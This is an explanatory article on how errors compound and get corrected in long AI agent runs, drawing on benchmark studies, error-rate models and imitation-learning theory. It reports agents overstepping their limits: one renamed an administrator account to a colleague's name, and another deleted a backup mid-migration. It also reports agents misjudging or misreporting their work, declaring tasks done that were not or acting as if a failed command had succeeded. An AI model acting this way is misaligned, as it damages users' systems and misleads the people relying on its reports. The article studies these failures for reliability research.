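# Error compounding and self-correction in long AI agent runs

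## What a long agent run is and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Fixing a piece of software or filling in a tax form can take dozens or hundreds of these rounds, and developers are now considering much longer tasks. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a November 2026 article for software engineers, deals with tasks that take days or weeks. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, covers agents that run indefinitely. An agent can make a mistake in any round, and mistakes can add up, which researchers call error compounding. An agent may also find and fix its own mistakes, which they call self-correction. Whether a long run ends well depends largely on whether the agent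 corrects its mistakes before they add up.

### One run in full

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 175 office tasks in a simulated software firm. The firm has internal websites for code, documents, project plans and chat. A second language model plays the staff, each of whom has a name, a role and a list of responsibilities.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces a released run in which the agent used Amazon Nova Pro, a 2024 model that is weak by today's standards. The agent's instructions were to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then to copy the repository and start a server.

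The agent was using the chat system through an administrator's account. Its second action in the browser opened the page for managing users, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". (Xu and colleagues describe this as renaming another user, which does not match the record.) The directory now listed two users called Alex Turner, the agent and, presumably, the colleague it was supposed to ask.

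The agent then guessed addresses for the repository and a wiki, and ran two web searches. When none of this worked, it opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". From then on, each time the program prompted it to continue, it answered only that it was waiting for Alex Turner. It gave that answer 81 times, until the run stopped after 22 minutes with no repository, no server, and an administrator account still under the wrong name.

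This run is a useful example because every step in the chain is visible and none is unusual, though a single run by an old model is no evidence of how often such failures happen. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the way the steps connect.

### The loop, and what the model sees

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model, usually called the harness, assembles a text known as the prompt, which initially contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, and the user's request. The model responds to the prompt with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.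 This repeats until the model responds with a message instead.

A *step* is one pass through this loop, an action and the observation that follows. A *run* is one attempt at one task, from first step to last. A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, with every action, observation and piece of written reasoning. Wang and colleagues write it as a sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, a₍T₋₁₎, o₍T₎, x₍T₎, where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action and o is the observed result. Usage varies. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, and Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call a run an episode in *The Horizon Gap*.

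Codex sends each request to the model independently, and the model retains nothing from previous calls, so it has only the prompt to go on. By step 50, most of that prompt may be reasoning, commands and command output from earlier in the run, including any mistaken conclusion from step 10.

The harness in the Alex Turner run also gave the agent its history at each step. After the message to Mike Chen went out, that history contained a question to Alex and a statement that the agent was waiting for him. The obvious continuation was another statement that it was waiting, and each repetition made the pattern longer.

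A long run can outgrow the context window, which is the limit on how much text a model can handle in one call. When a Codex prompt grows past a threshold, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with something shorter. In an early version, the model wrote a summary and the run continued from that. An error in such a summary is hard to catch because the model can no longer see the detail that could have exposed it.

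### Errors, failures and repairs

Wang and colleagues define a task by an outcome that must hold at the end, conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. For the Alex Turner task, the outcome was a copied repository and a running server, and the permitted actions did not include changes to the user directory. The agent failed to get the server running, and it also renamed an account, which would have violated the specification even if the server had been running.

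An *error* is a step that leaves the agent's beliefs or its surroundings in a wrong state, whether or not the task later fails. A belief here is anything that later steps take as given. The renaming put the surroundings in a wrong state. The message to Mike Chen also produced the false belief that the agent had asked Alex Turner. A *failure* is a run that ends without the task done as specified. Many errors don't lead to failure. For example, an agent may mistype a file name, get an error message from the operating system, and then type the name correctly.

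*Detection* and *recovery* can each occur between an error and a failure. Detection means that something in the run flags the error, and recovery means that something repairs the wrong state. Detection can occur without recovery, since an agent can flag a problem and carry on regardless. In the Alex Turner run neither occurred, although the screen showed two Alex Turners in the directory and Mike Chen's name in the conversation header.

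Self-correction means that the agent detects an error and recovers from it without being told about it. The alternative is an external check, meaning a test, tool, second model or person that can show the error independently. Wang and colleagues name three controls that would have suited this run. A rule could have barred writes to the user directory. Comparing the name in the message with the recipient's name would have caught the misdirected question. A limit on identical waiting replies could have brought in a person long before the 81st.

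Errors also differ in what it takes to undo them. If the wrong state is inside the agent, the harness can in principle restore a copy saved before the mistake. That would have removed the false belief about Alex Turner but left the account renamed, because the account is in another system. Changing the name back takes another action, which could also go wrong. The message to Mike Chen can't be undone, and the agent can only send another one. Restoring a saved copy can also cause new errors, since an agent restored to a point before it paid a bill has no record of the payment and may pay again.

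Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers, and 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The model classified each call in isolation, and some of the calls may have been simulations.

### Why length matters

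A long run differs from a series of short ones because its steps depend on each other. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, gives debugging a complex system as an example of a truly long task in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates periodically. Each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. By contrast, 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. A mistake in one of those problems doesn't affect the next.

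Xu and colleagues describe an example from office work. The agent had to move a project's unfinished items to the next work period, notify the people responsible, copy the code and run a script that measures its test coverage, write a report, and revise the report after comments from a simulated manager. It completed the first two steps and copied the code, but could not run the script. It then wrote no report, so there was nothing to revise. Out of eight points, the agent lost one for the failed script and three for the steps after it.

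Another difficulty is that the result the loop returns after each action concerns that action, not the whole task. A mistyped command brings an error message at once, but the renaming was a valid operation for an administrator, so the software returned no error. The programs that score the tasks in Xu and colleagues' benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) check the output only after the agent has submitted it, too late for the agent to correct a mistake. Outside a benchmark, the first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint a week later, and sometimes there will be no sign at all.

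The loop also has no independent check on whether the task is finished. It ends when the model stops requesting tools, so the agent decides when the work is done. In another of Xu and colleagues' tasks, an agent asked a coworker whom it should introduce itself to next and was told Chen Xinyi. It never contacted her, but treated the task as complete. The agent in the Alex Turner run had the opposite problem and never stopped. In both cases the agent misjudged the state of the task, and nothing outside it corrected the mistake in time.

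### Four measures of length

People call agent runs "long" in at least four senses, and a run can be long in one sense but short in another.

The most direct measure of a run's length is the number of steps. Xu and colleagues count each call to the model as one step, and their most successful agent needed about 27 per task on average. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "horizon" for the number of sequential decisions a task *requires*. A run can take more steps than that when things go wrong, and Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A plot of failures against steps taken will therefore partly reflect failures making runs longer. The Alex Turner run took 98 actions, of which only two changed anything outside the agent.

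Tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, measure the volume of material in a run. The prompt's current length can be much smaller than the total number of tokens the model has received. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt, the prompt is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has received about five million in total because the harness resends the history every time. The context window limits the prompt's length at any given moment, not this total. The prompt doesn't necessarily grow with the number of steps, since a harness that summarises aggressively can keep it within a small window even on a task of many steps.

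Clock time is how long the agent runs. The Alex Turner run took 22 minutes, mostly spent waiting, and a faster model would have produced the same 81 replies sooner. In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked for a median of around 45 seconds before stopping, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

Human working time is how long a task would take a skilled person, regardless of how long the agent takes. METR uses it for its 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent should complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the time horizon in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explained that the time horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace at that success rate, not the time it can work independently. Agents are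 typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a "five-hour" task may take an agent well under an hour. A success rate on such tasks therefore doesn't measure how an agent performs when left alone for five hours.

### Three questions

If each step has a small chance of error, longer runs will have more errors on average. But that chance may change during a run. It could rise as the prompt fills with the agent's own output, jump after a first mistake, or fall once the hard part is over.

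An agent could work through thousands of steps despite making many errors if it repairs most of them, but an agent that repairs none needs to be almost perfect at each step. It also matters whether the agent finds an error unaided or only after a test or a person points it out.

Most measurements of agents come from tasks with a defined end and a way to score the result, in environments that researchers can reset. An agent that runs a company's chat system for a month, with no person reviewing or correcting its steps, has none of these, and some of its errors will be messages it has already sent.

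## The arithmetic of compounding errors, with and without recovery

Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of error at every step and that a single error ruins the run. Write e for the per-step error rate and n for the number of steps. The agent gets through one step without an error with probability 1 − e, through two with probability (1 − e)(1 − e), and through the whole run with probability

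success = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate e of 1% per step and no recovery, a 10-step run succeeds 90% of the time, a 100-step run 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step run about once in 23,000 attempts. A 100-step run contains one error on average, but 37% of such runs have none and some have several.

With a per-step error rate of e, the probability of success halves roughly every 0.69/e steps, which is about 70 steps at a 1% error rate and 700 at 0.1%. To succeed in 90% of runs of n steps, an agent needs an error rate of about 0.105/n, or roughly 0.1% for 100 steps and 0.01% for 1,000. Halving the error rate doubles the run length an agent can complete at a given success rate. At any constant error rate above zero, the probability of success approaches zero as runs get longer.

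The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from an error (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). The algebra is sound, so any dispute about the formula is about whether real systems meet these assumptions.

### Unequal steps and linked errors

Steps differ in difficulty, so in general the probability of success is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), where eᵢ is the error rate at step i. If the error rate never drops below some fixed level above zero, the probability of success still goes to zero as the run gets longer. If the error rate falls quickly enough that the rates add up to a finite total, the probability levels off. For example, an agent whose main danger is misreading the task might have a 10% risk of error at the first step and half the previous risk at each later step.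 It would succeed about 81% of the time whether the run lasted 20 steps or 20,000.

Errors may also cluster in certain runs. Suppose half of an agent's runs are on familiar tasks, where it makes no errors, and the other half are on tasks where it has a 2% error rate per step. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent succeeds in 57% of 100-step runs, compared with 37% if every run had a 1% error rate. Over 1,000 steps, it succeeds in 50% of runs instead of almost none, even though it never repairs an error. A success rate that stops falling as runs get longer is therefore weak evidence that an agent recovers from its errors, because some of the long runs may be easy.

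Links between errors can also lower accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks with a single correct output falls faster than the formula predicts. It drops sharply at lengths of roughly 10 to 300, though the language models can handle about 100,000 tokens. The study accounts for this with a model in which an error at one position affects accuracy at all the others. That model fits the pattern but is not derived from how the networks work.

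Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that small errors build up in attention, the part of a language model that draws on earlier text, until they cross a threshold and the model writes something wrong. Their two-parameter curve closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. Both studies concern a model working through a repetitive sequence, without the new observations an agent gets after each action, so they bear more on errors within a step than between steps.

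### Adding recovery

The assumption that matters most for agents is that every error is fatal, but some errors, such as a mistyped file name, are easy to fix.

Suppose the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage. The chance of a fatal error at each step is then e(1 − r), and the formula becomes

success = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e = 0.01) and repairs 90% of its errors (r = 0.9), the fatal error rate is 0.1% per step. Success over 100 steps is then 90%, compared with 37% without recovery. Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect on success as making a tenth as many. Success still declines as runs get longer, and falls to 37% at 1,000 steps.

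Repairs can also take time, since an agent may act on a false belief for a while before something exposes it. A two-state model allows for this. At each step the agent is either on track or off track. When it is on track, it has a chance e of going off, and when it is off track, it has a chance c of getting back. Let p be the chance that the agent is on track. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so e × p = c × (1 − p), which gives

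p = c / (c + e)

If an agent on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and an agent off track has a 10% chance of recovering, the long-run probability of being on track is 0.1/0.11, or about 91%. For an agent that starts on track, the probability falls to roughly this level within about 30 steps and stays there however long the run is.

The table compares these models at an error rate of 1% per step. The last row is a mixture in which one error in 100 is permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. After any other error, the agent has a 10% chance per step of getting back on track.

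| Model | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error is fatal | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| Agent repairs 90% of errors at once | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Agent has a 10% chance per step of getting back on track | 94% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Same, but one error in 100 is permanent | 94% | 90% | 83% | 37% |

Fatal errors make an agent less likely to succeed as its run gets longer, but errors it can repair don't necessarily have this effect. In the last row, fatal errors hardly matter at 100 steps but cause most of the failures by 10,000 steps. Over a long enough run, an agent's rate of fatal errors matters more than its total error rate.

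The 91% is the chance that the agent is on track at a given moment, and the run succeeds only if the agent is on track when it stops. A final check can therefore help. If the agent spends its last 20 steps only finding and repairing errors, and makes no new ones, the chance of ending off track falls from 9% to about 1%. Recovery also takes time. Each spell off track lasts 10 steps on average, and an agent that needs 1,000 steps of useful work will take about 1,100 steps in total.

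A constant chance of recovery is an optimistic assumption. In the Alex Turner run, the agent gave the same waiting reply 81 times. An agent with a 10% chance of recovery at each step would stay off track for that long about once in 5,000 times. More likely, the chance of recovery in that run was close to zero from the start.

Miranda proposes fitting both the fatal-error formula and the two-state model to data on success at different lengths, using systems that work with a strict checker. One such checker is the proof assistant Lean, which rejects invalid steps and lets the system back up and try again. If the two-state model fits better, then on Miranda's account what matters is whether a system has such a checker, not whether it writes one token at a time. The experiment would have to keep task difficulty constant, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a similar curve.

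### LeCun's argument

The formula's best-known use is as an argument against language models in general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made this argument on social media in 2023 and repeated it in lectures. LeCun (2024) said in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at Harvard, that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far.

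LeCun pictures all possible texts as the branches of a tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, so the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun calls this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and proposes a system that predicts the results of possible action sequences and picks the one that best meets its objectives.

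The conclusion needs the same three assumptions, applied to tokens instead of steps. LeCun's Harvard slide doesn't state them, but PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version that includes the words "assuming independence of errors". The assumption that errors can't be repaired is built into the tree, because a path that leaves a branch can't rejoin it.

The simplest reply is that models do correct themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* points out that a model reasoning in writing can write a wrong answer, then revise it to the right one. The chance of a wrong final answer then rises and later falls, which can't happen if errors only accumulate.

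LeCun could respond by counting a text that contains a mistake and its correction as correct. That would preserve the formula, but e would then cover only the mistakes that the model never corrects. The argument doesn't show how large e is, or that it stays the same as the text grows.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the idea that all tokens carry the same risk. They divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a large majority that grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With k key tokens out of n, their formula is

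P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_non, the error rate on ordinary tokens, approaches zero as context builds up. The result depends on how k grows. If k levels off at some maximum, so does the chance of error. If it grows with the logarithm of n, correctness declines as a power of n, which is much slower than exponential decay. Growth with the square root of n falls in between. For instance, with e_key at 1% and e_non at zero, a 10,000-token text would have 100 key tokens and a 37% chance of being correct, whereas a uniform 1% error rate would leave it almost none.

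This weakens LeCun's conclusion less than it first appears to. Arbuzov and colleagues mainly cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, a share they describe as "small and stable". A stable share means that k grows in proportion to n, so the decay is still exponential, only slower. At 9%, the 10,000-token text would have 900 key tokens and about one chance in 8,500 of being correct. The idea that k grows more slowly than n is a hypothesis, and Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

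They also doubt that errors are independent. In their account, most slips, such as an odd choice of synonym, have no effect on what follows. After a mistake on a key token, however, the model keeps its later text consistent with the mistake, so the result is fluent but wrong.

A commenter called Razied, whom the LessWrong post quotes, builds a stronger version of LeCun's argument on this point. A model learns to continue text written by people, but when it generates text it has to continue its own. In a chess commentary, it might write that the queen has been captured when it is still on the board. That mistake is rare in chess books, so the model is now continuing a kind of text it has hardly seen. It treats the mistake as true, and its next moves make even less sense. Razied thought that fixing this would take a large amount of training data containing the model's own mistakes and their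 corrections, and that this much data would never exist.

The debate below the post includes a mathematical form of this argument. If a model's predictions differ at all from the real distribution of human text, a long passage it writes will be exponentially less probable, as human text, than a typical human passage of the same length. The post's author accepts this but denies that the passage will therefore be false or incoherent, arguing that almost any two sources of long texts differ in this way and that what matters is whether each continuation makes sense given what came before.

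### Copying an expert

Razied was drawing on research in imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses records of an expert's work to train the program to predict what the expert would do in each situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the program's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the run.

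Suppose a program trained to imitate an expert disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the *expert* meets, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the program's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the T opportunities to make a first mistake, and the other from the up to T steps of loss that may follow, since a mistake may put the program in situations the expert never met. For example, a program that learned to drive from a careful driver has no examples of getting back from the verge.

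Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that mistakes can grow this fast, citing an example from Kääriäinen on predicting sequences. The expected number of mistakes in that example is the same as in the two-state model when the chance of getting back on track equals the chance of leaving it. With ε at 0.1%, the program makes an expected 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. Without compounding, it would make 0.1 and 0.2. The growth eventually slows, and on very long sequences the program is wrong about half the time.

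The formula (1 − e)ⁿ gives the chance of a run with no errors, while the quadratic result is an upper bound on the total harm done by the errors that occur. A single early mistake rules out an error-free run, but the harm it does depends on how long the program stays off course.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The expert first performs the task, and the program trains on the record. Next the program performs the task itself, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action. Those labels join the training data, the program trains again, and the cycle repeats. The program learns what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

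The bound on the extra cost then becomes uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the *program* meets, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the expert's cost of finishing from there. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the bound grows only linearly with T. If the expert cannot repair some mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. Interactive correction therefore helps only to the extent that the expert can recover from the program's mistakes.

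Plain copying doesn't always lead to quadratic growth either. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2024 theorem by Foster and colleagues about programs that learn by maximising the probability they give to the expert's recorded actions, as language models do when they learn to predict the next token. The log-probabilities of the separate actions add up to the log-probability of the whole run, so the training fits whole runs. If the program could learn the expert's own policy, the gap in quality between its runs and the expert's shrinks as the number of recorded runs grows, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as runs get longer. The result assumes that each whole run gets a single quality score between 0 and 1.

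The guarantee fails when no version of the model can reproduce the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues note that this may well be true of a model of limited size trained on internet text. They prove that next-token prediction can then produce a model that gets worse as sequences get longer, even when a much better model was available. Any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this problem to some degree. A different method could in principle avoid it with the same data, but they show that for a simplified class of models, no efficient algorithm can remove it entirely, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

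### What carries over to agents

A language model's initial training is a form of behaviour cloning, and because an agent's prompt fills up with the agent's own output, the model faces the problem Ross and Bagnell described. But developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and receives a score. Like DAgger, this exposes the model to situations that its own mistakes create, but it usually provides no expert to supply the right action, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't carry over.

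The role of u does carry over, because it depends on the task as well as on the agent. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was moving a database and deleted the backup before the transfer had finished. If the transfer then fails, even a perfect agent taking over couldn't recover the data. In another example, a shell command failed for lack of permission, and the agent carried on as though it had worked. A competent person could have fixed that in a minute, so u was small, but the agent had no chance of recovering until it noticed the error message.

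In their survey of long-horizon agents, Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". One use of a null model is to show when other causes are involved. Wang, Bai and colleagues write that small per-step error rates compound, and give the example of a robot that reliably moves a coloured cube in one step but fails completely when the task takes three. Independent errors can't explain that result, because an agent with 95% success on each step would complete three steps 86% of the time. For its success to fall below 5%, it would have to fail more than 60% of single steps. The cause must be something the single-step task didn't test, such as planning the order of the moves or remembering the goal between them.

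## Experiments on whether accuracy falls as a run goes on

The formula (1 − e)ⁿ assumes that a late step is no more likely to go wrong than an early one. Testing this requires a task whose steps are all equally hard. Ordinary office or programming work is a poor choice because longer jobs usually involve harder decisions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used sums instead in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

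### Keeping a running total

In one experiment, a language model first receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each later message contains one word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model is given the knowledge and the plan, so it only has to carry out the plan. Its answers stay in the prompt, as in an agent's loop, but it gets no feedback on whether they are right.

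Sinha and colleagues gave this task to seven open-weight models, four from the Qwen3 family and three from Gemma 3, ranging in size from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 steps without an error. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce the same result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first step.

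The researchers also scored each step separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong. One mistake therefore didn't count against later steps, but the score still fell as runs went on, which means the per-step error rate was rising.

The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell fastest when they had to look up the numbers, add them and keep the total all at once.

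### Mistakes in the history

The rise has two possible causes. The prompt gets longer with each step, and it also fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose what share of these were wrong.

Accuracy was lower at step 100 than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it has the same source as a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. On this account, the model produces a likely continuation of its prompt, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

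Larger models with more than 200 billion parameters each (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at step 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Reasoning made the bigger difference. When the Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before each answer, their accuracy at step 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. The models also didn't refer to their earlier answers when thinking, and the software removed old thinking from the prompt. All the words were still in the prompt, so a model could in principle recalculate the total. An agent that has already changed something outside the prompt may not be able to start over in this way.

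Other remedies worked less well. Asking models to check their previous total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the checking soon filled their context windows. Qwen3's thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this suits tasks where the model needs to carry forward only the latest total.

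Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, working without reasoning, could not reliably add more than six numbers. Among the models that used reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers correctly at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions, and Gemini's to one in 540.

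Evidence that self-conditioning matters in real agent runs is weaker. Sinha and colleagues searched another team's annotated records of failed runs for agents that repeated or built on their own mistakes. They found this pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. They note that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake simply because it can't do the task, regardless of what is in its history.

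### Snowballing, then and now

Two years earlier, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar effect within single answers. The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", and when that answer was wrong they invented support for it. GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When asked about the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models therefore had the knowledge to avoid these errors, but made them to stay consistent with their wrong first answer.

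Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced the number of wrong answers, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in newer open-weight models writing long factual answers. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported. The relative increase in risk was 8% for the smallest model and 71% for the model with 8 billion parameters. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 74% for the smallest model to 29% for the 8-billion-parameter model. After an unsupported claim, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was unsupported about 50% of the time.

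Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable holds only for the relative rise in errors within an answer. On one of the three tests, the share of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11% to about 28% for the largest. The largest model was more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest was at the beginning. Some of the rise may come from models stating the facts they know best first.

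### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

A rising error rate should make accuracy fall faster than the formula predicts. Hou, Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave three kinds of task to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, though not every model did every task. Without using a calculator or writing code, the models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add two long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics.

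None of the 19 curves of accuracy against length fitted a constant error rate. Hou and colleagues fitted this formula instead:

success = exp(−β₀ × N × αᴺ⁻¹)

Here N is the length of the task, β₀ is the base error rate, and α is the factor by which the error rate is multiplied for each unit of length. If α is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. At 1.01, the error rate per step in a 100-step task is about 2.7 times that in a one-step task.

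Three other curves fitted the data about as well, so the experiment establishes that accuracy falls faster than exponentially, but not the exact shape of the curve. Hou and colleagues also scored each answer only as right or wrong as a whole, so their results don't show whether the model got worse as it went along or whether a longer problem made errors more likely at every position, including the first.

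The second possibility is realistic, because length can make a simple step harder, such as copying the next number in a list. In *SepSeq* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 copied lists of up to 256 numbers perfectly, but got only 14% of lists with 257 to 512 numbers right. A constant error rate can't produce such a drop, because a model that copied 256 numbers correctly nine times in ten would copy 512 correctly about eight times in ten. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), accuracy fell with length for all the models tested. It also fell when a string of fixed length contained more near-identical passages, perhaps because the model had more trouble finding the right item to copy, though the copying itself was no harder.

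Accuracy does fall exponentially on some tasks. *seqBench* (2025) measures success on problems that need a known number of inference steps, and its results fit a constant error rate per step well. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of about 1.2% per step on this benchmark, although its accuracy fell faster than exponentially on Hou and colleagues' tasks. The shape of the decline seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

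### Which part of the work fails

One accuracy score can hide several different failures. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored three parts of a 400-step task separately. Qwen3-8B, without written reasoning, received one ledger record at a time, each with a short code and two numbers. It had to add the numbers, keep count of the records and flag any code it had seen before. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two computers.

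The count was never wrong in 16,000 steps. Errors in copying the code and adding the numbers stayed at 0.4% to 0.5% per step on one computer, with no clear rise, though the data don't rule out a modest one. Flagging repeated codes got worse. On the first computer, the chance per step of a first flagging mistake rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

Yet most of this rise came from the task getting harder, because the model had to check each code against a longer history. It missed codes from 5 or 40 steps back no more often late in the run than early on. Most of the late errors were either missed codes from 150 or 300 steps back, which could only occur later in the run, or new codes wrongly flagged as repeats. The model wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 of 3,740 after it, when it had many more earlier codes to confuse them with.

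Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count now failed in all 20 runs on both computers, while the errors in copying and adding hardly changed. Once the count was wrong, it rarely recovered, and on one computer 63% of all lines had the wrong count. Repeating the rules or listing the codes already seen, which was meant to help, also broke the count in most or all runs.

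Serval tested the effect of a single mistake by adding 10 to the model's count partway through otherwise undisturbed runs. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each of these steps would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' step-by-step score, because the model added one each time. In the two-state model from the previous section, these runs went off track and none recovered.

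An exact reminder of the count before every message corrected it within two steps in all 20 runs. When Serval restored the irrelevant text, the same reminder prevented all count errors. Without the reminder, the text caused errors in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. Giving the reminder only once, after the first error, was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs in which the count failed, four stayed correct to the end after the single reminder, and five never had the correct count again.

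The reminder came from a program that knew the true count. An agent would need a similar record that it could not corrupt, and for many kinds of state nobody has one. After step 173, larger models were also less likely to make a first mistake in flagging codes, with a chance per step of 1.3% at 8 billion parameters, 0.16% at 14 billion and 0.05% at 32 billion.

### Longer versions of realistic tasks

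Agents rarely count records or add up words, so other researchers have lengthened tasks that are closer to what agents actually do. But the extra steps usually bring extra problems.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON from existing tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They made each task longer by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks, then tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. As tasks got longer, success tended to hold steady or decline slowly and then drop sharply, at a length that differed between domains. Agents failed website tasks after very small extensions but could handle longer extensions of operating-system and database tasks.

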